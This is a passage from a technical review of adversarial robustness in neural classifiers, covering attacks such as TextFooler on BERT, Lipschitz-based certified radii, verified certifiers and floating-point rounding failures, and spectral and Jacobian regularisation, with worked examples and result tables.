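The tests used standard attacks on text, such as TextFooler, which finds the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and replaces them with synonyms until it changes. The table gives accuracy on clean text and under TextFooler. The "best other" column gives the highest score among four other defences.

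| Dataset | Classes | Clean, ordinary | Clean, subspace | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, best other | TextFooler, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 92.1% | 92.3% | 5.3% | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 94.7% | 93.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 92.1% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 29.4% | 46.3% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 2 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 33.5% |
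| MNLI (logical inference) | 3 | 84.4% | 84.2% | 7.7% | 18.4% | 21.6% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 91.3% | 91.6% | 24.8% | 47.2% | 34.1% |

These gains are far larger than RFI's, but discarding feature directions can't explain them by itself. The two added layers and the classifier are all linear, so together they are equivalent to a single output matrix of rank at most r. A classifier with K classes uses at most K − 1 feature directions, which is one for film reviews and three for news topics. A limit of five or more directions therefore still allows every decision rule that an ordinary output layer could learn. The benefit must come from how the extra losses change BERT's features during training, whereas RFI leaves the feature map unchanged.

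The ablation results fit this explanation. They show accuracy under TextFooler when Zheng and colleagues left out one component at a time:

| Version | IMDB | AGNews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |
| Without adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Without the independence loss | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Without the added layers | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |

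The full method's SST-2 score is 46.3% in the main results and 43.6% here. Zheng and colleagues credit the projection with most of the improvement, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Removing the added layers also removes the independence loss, which requires a kept part and a discarded part. With the layers but without the independence loss, scores are 6.6 points higher than with adversarial training alone on IMDB, 4.1 points higher on AGNews and 2.9 points lower on SST-2. Adding the independence loss then raises scores by between 12 and 37 points.

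Part of this gain may come from interfering with the attack's search. TextFooler selects word replacements by how much they change the class probability, so it has little to guide it when the probabilities hardly change. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with a film-review classifier. They divided its logits by a small constant, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any predictions. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, but recalibrating the model removed most of the apparent gain.

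Training can produce the same overconfidence by accident. When Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients during otherwise ordinary training, accuracy under TextFooler rose by about 29 points to 47.22%. The subspace method gained a similar amount on AGNews and SST-2 without adversarial training.

Zheng and colleagues report no test with a reset temperature. They found that TextFooler needed 2,674 queries per IMDB review against their model, compared with 702 against an ordinarily fine-tuned one, and treat this as a sign of robustness. However, an attack would also need more queries if it got no useful signal. Rerunning TextFooler on the raw logits, or at several temperatures, would help show whether robustness or a lack of signal explains the increase.

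## Certified radii from differences between output weights

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate proves that no input change shorter than some length, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction. For a classifier with a linear last layer, the proof requires only the logits, the differences between output weights and a limit on how fast the features can change with the input.

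### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, so that an input change δ moves the features by a vector v no longer than L‖δ‖. The lead of the predicted class c over class k, z_c − z_k, then changes by (w_c − w_k)·v. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the lead falls by at most L‖w_c − w_k‖‖δ‖. It stays positive as long as δ is shorter than

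(z_c − z_k) / (L‖w_c − w_k‖)

The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rival classes k.

This radius is the first-order boundary distance with the denominator ‖Jᵀ(w_c − w_k)‖ replaced by L‖w_c − w_k‖. The replacement is at least as large at every input, so the radius is a guarantee rather than an estimate. CCAR's radius τ has the same form without L, so it is a distance in feature space only.

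Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a more generic certificate, which treats the whole network as one function. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L_z with respect to the input, the certified radius is

margin / (√2 · L_z)

The √2 is the length of the vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of this vector with the logits is the lead of c over k.

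If a defender bounds L_z by multiplying L by the largest singular value of W, the pairwise certificate is at least as large as the generic one, because ‖w_c − w_k‖ is at most √2 times that singular value. If the defender can compute L_z directly for the whole network, either certificate may be larger.

### Comparing the bounds on the three-class example

The three-class example has weight rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and its Jacobian J has 1, 2 and 10 on the diagonal. The logits are 2, 1 and −3. The feature map is linear, so L is the largest singular value of J, which is 10. The vector w_1 − w_2 has length √2, so the pairwise certificate against class 2 is 1/(10√2) = 0.071. The certificate against class 3 is 5/(10√5) = 0.224. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.071.

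The largest singular value of WJ is 2.93, so the generic certificate gives a radius of 1/(√2 × 2.93) = 0.241. The true distance to the boundary is 0.447. The table includes two other ways to compute a bound.

| Calculation | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Generic, with separate constants for J and W multiplied (10 × 1.73) | 0.041 |
| Pairwise, with L = 10 | 0.071 |
| Generic, with the constant of WJ (2.93) | 0.241 |
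| Pairwise, after projecting the features onto the row space of W (L = 2) | 0.354 |
| Pairwise, with the length of Jᵀ(w_1 − w_2) | 0.447 |

All five values are valid, and they differ only in when the calculation takes a maximum. The constant L = 10 comes from the third pixel, which changes the third feature, and W gives that feature zero weight. A defender who bounds J without accounting for W therefore certifies a smaller radius, because the bound includes a change that affects no logit. Bounding the product WJ avoids this loss because its third column is zero.

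The generic bound is still below 0.447 because 2.93 measures the largest combined change in all three logits. The formula allows class 1's lead over class 2 to fall by √2 × 2.93 = 4.15 per unit of input change, while the real maximum is √5 = 2.24. Multiplying J by w_1 − w_2 before taking the length removes this overestimate too.

In the fourth row, projecting the features onto the row space of W leaves every logit unchanged, so it can't hinder an attacker. But it removes the irrelevant third feature from the bound, which makes the certified radius five times as large. In a deep network, this helps only if the projection can merge with a linear layer directly before W. If a ReLU separates the projection from that layer, the projection only adds another factor of 1 to the product of layer constants.

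For a nonlinear feature map, the best bound would use the largest value of ‖Jᵀ(w_c − w_k)‖ at any input near x, but this value is hard to compute. Brau's team notes that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's prediction is stable within a given distance is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long. Most certifiers instead bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This works because the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The example shows what can go wrong at a single junction between layers, and a deep network has dozens of them.

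### Exact certificates for sparse principal components

If the feature map is linear, h = Ax, then J equals A at every input and the first-order boundary distance is an exact certificate. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* uses this for classifiers whose features are principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. For each rival class k, the denominator is the length of the vector Aᵀ(w_c − w_k) for l2 limits and the sum of its absolute entries for l-infinity limits. Computing either radius takes one pass through the classifier and one matrix–vector product per rival class.

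The paper compares ordinary components, which usually give some weight to every pixel, with sparse ones, whose weights are mostly zero. On MNIST, each sparse component gave weight to roughly 39 of the 784 pixels, or about 5%. The paper argues that the zeros shrink the denominators and so increase both kinds of certified radius.

The argument is much stronger for l-infinity limits than for l2. In the paper's formulation, every component has length 1, whether sparse or ordinary. The absolute values of its entries therefore sum to at most √39 ≈ 6.2 if 39 entries are nonzero, compared with up to 28 if all 784 are. For l2, the largest singular value of A is exactly 1 with ordinary components, because they are also perpendicular to each other, and at least 1 with sparse ones. Sparsity therefore can't improve the general l2 bound, although it might increase the radius for a particular image.

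The experiments fit this interpretation. At an l-infinity limit of 0.1 on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components but left it above 95% with sparse ones. Under small l2 perturbations, the two performed similarly. However, these tests passed the components through a small nonlinear network, so the exact certificates did not apply and the paper reports no certified accuracies.

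### Lipschitz-margin training

A certificate is useful only if its radius is large, and ordinary training doesn't produce a large radius. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau et al. show that a ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but that this margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama introduced Lipschitz-margin training in 2018 to increase the certified radius directly. In the form Brau and colleagues describe, the training loss subtracts an offset from the true class's logit before applying softmax and cross-entropy. The offset is usually √2 · L_z · ε, the most that the margin can fall within the target radius ε. After the subtraction, the true class therefore has the largest logit only if the generic certificate covers the whole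 radius.

In the three-class example with ε = 0.3, the offset is √2 × 2.93 × 0.3 = 1.24. It lowers the logit of class 1 from 2 to 0.76, which is below class 2's logit of 1. The loss then treats the image as misclassified, even though the prediction is correct and the true distance, 0.447, is greater than ε. Training can reduce the loss by increasing the margin or lowering L_z. Scaling up all the output weights no longer helps by itself, because the offset grows by the same factor as the margin.

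Later researchers added a temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature increases the number of images certified at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

### Globally-Robust Networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier as an extra class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class c, the logit of the extra class is the largest value over k ≠ c of

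z_k + (L_c + L_k)ε

where L_k is a Lipschitz constant for logit k alone. This is the level that a rival could reach, relative to z_c, if it rose as fast as possible while z_c fell as fast as possible. If ⊥ has the largest logit, the network gives no answer. Otherwise, its answer is stable within ε.

This version assumes that the same input change is the worst case for both logits. Leino et al. also give a tighter version, which replaces L_c + L_k with a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two logits. If the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L, the first version uses L(‖w_c‖ + ‖w_k‖) and the second uses L‖w_c − w_k‖.

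In the three-class example with ε = 0.06, the first version gives ⊥ a logit of 1 + 20 × 0.06 = 2.2. This exceeds class 1's logit of 2, so the network gives no answer. The pairwise version gives ⊥ a logit of 1 + 14.1 × 0.06 = 1.85, which is below 2, so the network certifies class 1. The advantage grows when the weight rows share a large component. For rows (5, 1) and (5, −1), the sum of the lengths is 10.2, but the difference has length 2.

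Training doesn't require running an attack. The label ⊥ is never correct, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises every training image that the network misclassifies or can't certify. A variant modelled on TRADES adds a penalty on the difference between the predictions with and without ⊥. TRADES estimates the worst case with an attack, which may miss it, whereas the variant uses a bound that can only overestimate it.

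The constants are global, meaning they hold for all inputs. A local constant, which only has to hold near one image, is usually smaller but must be recalculated for each image. Leino and colleagues prove that global constants need not reduce what a classifier can certify. If some classifier certifies a finite set of points with local constants, points from different classes must be more than 2ε apart. A function that grows at a constant rate with distance from the boundary between the classes can then certify the same points with its global constant. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a function or that the function would work on new images.

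On MNIST, the method certified and correctly classified 63% of test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, several percentage points more than earlier deterministic methods. A perturbation of that length could change every pixel by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Last layer normalisation

Making every layer preserve length also avoids the losses from multiplying layer constants. A linear layer does this if its matrix is orthogonal, which means all its singular values are 1. ReLU shrinks some changes, so these networks often use an activation that sorts pairs of numbers. The feature map then has L = 1, which equals the product of the layer constants.

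Earlier networks of this kind also gave W perpendicular rows of length 1. Any two such rows are √2 apart, so the pairwise and generic certificates are the same. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that keeping the rows perpendicular makes training difficult when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, each row must stay perpendicular to 99 others, so turning one row to improve its class forces the others to turn too.

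Last layer normalisation keeps each row of the weight matrix at length 1 but lets its direction change freely. The pairwise certificate with L = 1 still applies.

On CIFAR-100, this change to the last layer raised the clean accuracy of a 15-layer network by 4.80 points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 4.71 points. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. Across several architectures, the gains exceeded three points in clean accuracy and four in certified accuracy.

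The larger benefit probably comes from the network now being able to learn each row without changing the others. A better arrangement of the rows probably explains little of the improvement, since 100 rows in the optimal simplex are only 0.5% further apart than perpendicular ones.

Singla and colleagues also tried leaving W unconstrained, but its rows became long and the certified radii were small. They attribute the small radii to the larger values of ‖w_c − w_k‖. Length alone can't be the cause, because rescaling W and b by the same factor leaves the radius unchanged. A more likely explanation is that long rows let the network reach a low cross-entropy loss while its features remain close to the boundary. Fixing the length of the rows prevents this.

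The paper's gains on CIFAR-10 come from other changes. Combining a new activation with a loss term that rewards larger certificates raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 5.81 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.29 points.

### Current certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to have the best deterministic l2 results. Its network multiplies the features by orthogonal matrices, shifts some features by one position to mix neighbouring parts of the image, and replaces some feature values with their absolute values. None of these steps can increase the l2 norm of a change to the input. The certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for the rival classes.

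The CIFAR-10 results below include AOL and BRONet, two earlier designs with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 equal 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424 in l2 norm.

| Network | Generated training images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
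| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training data matters a lot at the larger radii. Without it, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies fewer images at a radius of 108/255 than the smaller version, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

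On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The paper's table lists a BRONet with only 86 million parameters at 40.7%, although the paper describes LipNeXt's result as an improvement of three points. The BRONet was trained on generated images, however, and LipNeXt was not. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy and the earlier LiResNet has 14.2%.

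These radii are small compared with the usual test limits. The largest is about a quarter of the l2 length of a change of 8/255 in every entry, so it covers a change of just under 2/255 in every entry. The 20 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 0.5, much higher than the best certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424. Some of this difference may come from robustness that the certified networks have but their certificates don't cover.

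*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names one other approach among the best for l2 certificates, randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes under noise with standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

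where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Brau's team points out that this is another pairwise Lipschitz certificate. Each transformed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so the difference between two has a constant of at most 2/σ. The noise alone determines these constants, which means that the method works with any classifier. But the system can only estimate the probabilities, so it needs many runs per image and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

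### The cost in clean accuracy

With generated images added to the training data, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has become fairly small. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, less than three points below the 95.28% of the ordinary ResNet-18 in the RFI experiments. Without the extra images, the best LipNeXt reaches 85.0%, about ten points below the ResNet-18.

Certified models still lose a lot of clean accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 75%, compared with 57.0% for the LipNeXt trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for the one trained for a radius of 1. Adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench average 73.12%, so proving robustness reduces clean accuracy much more than training to resist known attacks does.

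The training target accounts for part of this, as the 16-point difference between the two LipNeXt models shows. AOL has the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, it certifies more images at 108/255 than any LipNeXt model in the table, but its clean accuracy is about ten points or more lower. Restricting networks to layers with known Lipschitz constants may also contribute. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau's team knows of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

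### A formally verified certifier

Software can compute certified radii incorrectly even when the formula behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious errors in the software for Globally-Robust Networks. One occurred when an earlier layer had very small weights. The researchers repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary MNIST network's second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the program computed Lipschitz constants far below the true ones. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

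The program also handled ties incorrectly. It was meant to exclude only the predicted class when computing the largest rival logit, but it excluded every class tied with it as well. It therefore certified any radius for an input that gave all classes the same logit, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary.

The software's method was also a problem because it estimated each layer's largest singular value by power iteration. Power iteration repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. For the Jacobian in the three-class example, starting from a vector of four ones gives estimates of 5.12 and then 9.99, while the true value is 10.

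Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, and then takes one more square root for each replacement. On the same Jacobian, this gives 10.25 with no replacements, 10.004 with one and 10.000003 with two.

One certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against a mathematical specification. It computes the pairwise certificate using exact fractions throughout. Its guarantee covers only a narrow class of networks, fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

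Certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Verification lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 points compared with the original software. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the certifier proved 95.74% of predictions stable, and standard attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 points higher.

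### Certificates that fail in floating-point arithmetic

The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes its logits exactly, but real networks round after every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that the slack in Lipschitz certificates isn't enough to absorb this rounding.

On the three networks from the 2025 study, Murray found pairs of inputs that received different predictions in 32-bit arithmetic, although the certifier had ruled this out. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no failures at the radii used for testing.

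An attacker who controls the weights can produce failures at those radii too. Murray added one million to every feature of the MNIST network and adjusted the constants b to cancel the effect on the logits. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the certificate, which depends on L, the logits and the differences between output weights. The added constant changes neither L nor the weights. But 32-bit numbers near one million are spaced 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the features' useful variation.

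The altered network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test predictions at a radius of 0.3. Murray showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding, for each, an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10). The search could have missed other false certificates.

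Murray's certifier requires the top logit to exceed each other logit by more than ε times their pairwise Lipschitz constant, plus a separate bound on rounding error. This bound must cover every input within the radius. A larger Lipschitz constant can't replace it, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The standard version uses worst-case estimates of rounding error, and a second version tightens them with measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. The table gives certified accuracies.

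| Data | Radius | Clean | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It loses many certificates only on CIFAR-10, where the inputs can be about 207 times as long as the certified radius, so the rounding bound is large relative to the margin needed for certification. A network with the same architecture lost few certificates on handwritten characters, where that ratio was 35. The CIFAR-10 bound was already loose in exact arithmetic. The certifier proved 46.1% of the predictions stable and attacks changed at least 33.4%, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

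Murray also computes the layer constants in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which cuts the time for the CIFAR-10 network from hours to 19.5 seconds. The program covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it can't yet check the record ImageNet results. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates the updates that keep its matrices orthogonal, resetting them to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data. Its certified accuracies therefore depend on how closely the stored matrices match those in the proof, as well as on rounding when the network runs.

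## Regularising the feature map instead of the output layer

Networks with a proven Lipschitz constant limit how fast their features can change, but they need special layers and are less accurate on clean images. A less demanding option is to train an ordinary network with a penalty on large feature changes. This gives no guarantee for any particular image, but it adds little computation.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, argue for penalising the layers of the feature map but not the output layer. Developers often train a feature map on one task, then discard its output weights W and fit new ones for another task. Any robustness that depended on the old W is lost.

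### A lower bound on adversarial distance

The adversarial distance of a correctly classified image is the length of the shortest input change that alters its predicted class. Suppose the network predicts class c at x, and a change no longer than R makes it predict class k. Yang and colleagues prove that this change must have at least the length

cos(h, w_c − w_k) · ‖h‖ / max ‖J‖

The cosine is taken of the angle between the features h and the weight difference w_c − w_k. The norm ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of the feature Jacobian, and the maximum is taken over all inputs within distance R of x. This version assumes the constants b are zero.

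The product of the first two factors is the distance in feature space from h to the boundary with class k. The denominator is the fastest rate at which an input change can move the features, so dividing by it converts a feature distance into an input distance. The result is the pairwise certified radius, except that the Lipschitz constant only has to hold near x. The proof considers only changes up to R, so it can't guarantee a distance greater than R.

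In the three-class example, the features (2, 1, 10) have length 10.25, and their cosine with w_1 − w_2 = (1, −1, 0) is 0.069. Multiplying the length by the cosine gives 0.707, and dividing that by the largest singular value of J gives 0.071, the same as the pairwise certificate.

Multiplying W by ten makes w_c − w_k ten times as long but doesn't change its direction, so the cosine stays the same. The other two factors don't involve W, so rescaling the output weights doesn't change the bound.

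Rotating the rows of W can increase the cosine only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues analyse neural collapse, in which gradient descent from small initial weights rotates each w_k towards its class's vertex of the simplex. With ten classes, the cosine becomes 0.745 for every pair. No other W does better for all classes at once, because a boundary between two vertices can't be further from both than half the distance between them, so any further improvement has to come from the feature map.

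Making the features longer doesn't help by itself either, since doubling every feature doubles J as well. Yang and colleagues therefore try to reduce J and leave the length of h unconstrained.

### From the bound to a penalty

Finding the largest ‖J‖ near every training image would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps. They consider J only at x itself. They then replace ‖J‖ with the product of the layers' largest singular values, which is at least as large if the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. Finally, they replace the product with a sum of squares, which is easier to differentiate. For a network with N layers, the penalty is

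(γ/2) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ²_{N−1})

where σ_l is the largest singular value of layer l and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato had proposed the same penalty in 2017, but with the output layer's σ_N² included. Comparing the two versions tests the effect of that one term.

Training can reduce the feature-only penalty without improving robustness by moving scale into the output layer. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has no bias terms, and each layer's weight matrix has a largest singular value of 4. Dividing the first layer's weights by 4 and multiplying the last layer's by 4 changes these values to 1 and 16, but the network still computes the same function. The feature-only sum of squares falls from 16 to 1, while the all-layer sum rises from 32 to 257. Measuring adversarial distances avoids this problem, because rescaling doesn't move the decision boundary.

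### Distances measured with a black-box attack

Yang and colleagues measure l2 distances with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It adds random noise to the image until the prediction changes, then uses a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary. It estimates which way the boundary faces from the predictions at nearby points, and uses that estimate to find a boundary point closer to the original image. It repeats the process 40 times.

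The simplest test is the XOR task, which has four points at (±1, ±1), with opposite corners in the same class. The best boundary follows the two axes and lies 1 unit from every point. The network had eight hidden units and trained for 15,000 passes, with the penalty active in the last 30%. Every version classified all four points correctly. Over ten runs, the feature-only penalty gave the largest average distance from the points to the boundary, while the all-layer penalty hardly moved the boundary.

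This is because the all-layer penalty mostly shrank the output weights, and shrinking them can't move the decision boundary. It also failed to control the hidden layer's norm, which the feature-only penalty kept down while the output weights grew. But both versions used the same γ, and a larger γ might have allowed the all-layer penalty to control the hidden layer too.

The other tests use images. The paper presents most of the results as plots, and the table shows how the feature-only penalty compares with no penalty.

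| Task | Network | Penalty active | Clean accuracy | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | Last 20% of training | Slightly lower | Higher |
| MNIST, new output layer | Same features, frozen | – | No loss | Higher |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Last 20% of training | Higher | Higher |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised features | ResNet-18 | Last 10% of training | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
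| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | First task only | About 96% either way | Much higher |
| ImageNet, then dogs, flowers or indoor scenes | ResNet-50 | First task only | Down by at most 2% | Up by at least 10% |

The second MNIST test best separates the effect of the features from that of the output layer. Yang and colleagues discarded each network's W and fitted a new one with the same logistic regression procedure. Features trained with the feature-only penalty still gave larger distances than those trained with the all-layer penalty or no penalty, and this difference must come from the features. In the first MNIST test, the feature-only penalty also increased distances more than the all-layer penalty did and reduced accuracy less.

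On CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the feature-only version. The difference is probably small because leaving out the output layer changes much less in a ResNet-18, where it is one of about 18 layers, than in the small networks, where it is one of only two. Most of the gain came from images that had been very close to a boundary.

The self-supervised test used Barlow Twins, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement in robustness as limited. The result can't be compared with a version that regularises every layer, because the output layer is added only after the features have been trained.

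In transfer learning, the best results came from using the penalty during ImageNet training and then fine-tuning without it. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced the distances. The bound doesn't explain why the stage matters, because a small J improves the bound at either stage.

These experiments support applying a penalty to the feature layers, at least in shallow networks. They provide little evidence about resistance to strong white-box attacks, because the Tangent Attack gives only an upper bound on each distance, and an attack with access to gradients may find a smaller perturbation. The penalised networks have ordinary gradients, so DeepFool or PGD would have been easy to run. Yang and colleagues also do not report accuracy at a standard perturbation limit.

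A 10% increase in distance is also small in absolute terms. A white-box attack on Pang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed a distance of 0.07. A 10% increase would raise that to 0.077, still far below the usual test limit of 0.5.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

An older study, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), did test the all-layer penalty against a white-box attack. It compared this penalty with a "data-dependent" one on the largest singular value of WJ, the Jacobian of the logits, computed separately at each training image. The data-dependent penalty discourages steep changes near the images but lets the network's output change quickly between classes, whereas the product of the layers' singular values limits how fast the logits can change at every possible input.

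They find the largest singular value of WJ with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies an input direction by WJ and then by (WJ)ᵀ. The direction approaches the leading right singular vector, which is the input direction that changes the logits most.

A PGD step is similar, since its backward pass also multiplies a vector by (WJ)ᵀ. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty are equivalent under these conditions:

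- The perturbation limit is so small that no ReLU switches on or off within it, which makes the network exactly linear there.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so each step discards the previous perturbation.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits.

With l2 distances for both inputs and logits, adversarial training then adds a multiple of the largest singular value of WJ to the loss. For other norms, it adds the largest possible logit change per unit of input change, each measured in its own norm.

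Ordinary adversarial training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but the first two seem to matter little in practice. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stay close to linear within the perturbation limit used in training. They also found that robustness levelled off as the step size grew, and that very large steps did not reduce it much.

The third condition is a bigger departure, because maximising cross-entropy favours changing the predicted class, and the best direction for that may differ from the one that changes the logits most. In the three-class example, the leading singular vector of WJ is about (0.29, 0.96, 0, 0). Moving along it produces a tie after a distance of 0.616, compared with 0.447 along the best direction, which is 43 degrees away.

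Roth and colleagues trained a convolutional network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, choosing the strength of each penalty to give roughly the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. The data-dependent penalty was as robust as adversarial training under a ten-step white-box PGD attack, and its clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 83.6% for adversarial training. The all-layer penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 81.5% and added hardly any robustness. The data-dependent penalty takes as much computation as PGD training.

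They also computed all the singular values of the feature Jacobian J at 200 test images. Both successful methods reduced these values considerably, while the all-layer penalty left them almost unchanged. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the quantity in the denominator of Yang and colleagues' bound. PGD perturbations aligned most with the leading singular vectors of J and progressively less with the later ones. The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew, as one would expect if J changes between the original and perturbed images.

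Batch normalisation may be one reason the all-layer penalty failed. It rescales each feature using batch statistics, so it can undo a reduction in the weights before it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clipping the largest singular values of the convolutions made the norms of the following batch-normalisation layers grow, and the expected gain in robustness did not appear. The paper proposes limiting each convolution and its batch normalisation as a single unit.

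Yang and colleagues' penalty is the all-layer penalty without its last term, and they trained networks of the same general kind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Dropping that term is unlikely to make such a network robust to PGD.

### Later tests of the singular-vector account

Some support for this account predates Roth and colleagues' study, in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). Khrulkov and Oseledets computed singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians from only 64 images. Adding one perturbation built from these vectors to 50,000 images fooled a network on more than 60% of them. The leading directions must therefore be quite similar across images.

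*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) measured the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. On MNIST images perturbed by DeepFool, adversarial training reduced the average norm to 0.143 without penalising it directly, and an explicit penalty reduced it to 0.055. The lower norm doesn't by itself imply more robustness, because dividing the last-layer weights W by 2.6 would reduce the norm of a logit Jacobian just as much.

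Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, built targeted attacks from several right singular vectors of the Jacobian. The attacks force up to 30 chosen classes to the top of the ranking in a chosen order. On ImageNet, they outperformed the previous best method on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. This shows that the singular vectors are practical attack directions, but it doesn't test whether the leading one dominates, because the vectors together span the whole row space of WJ.

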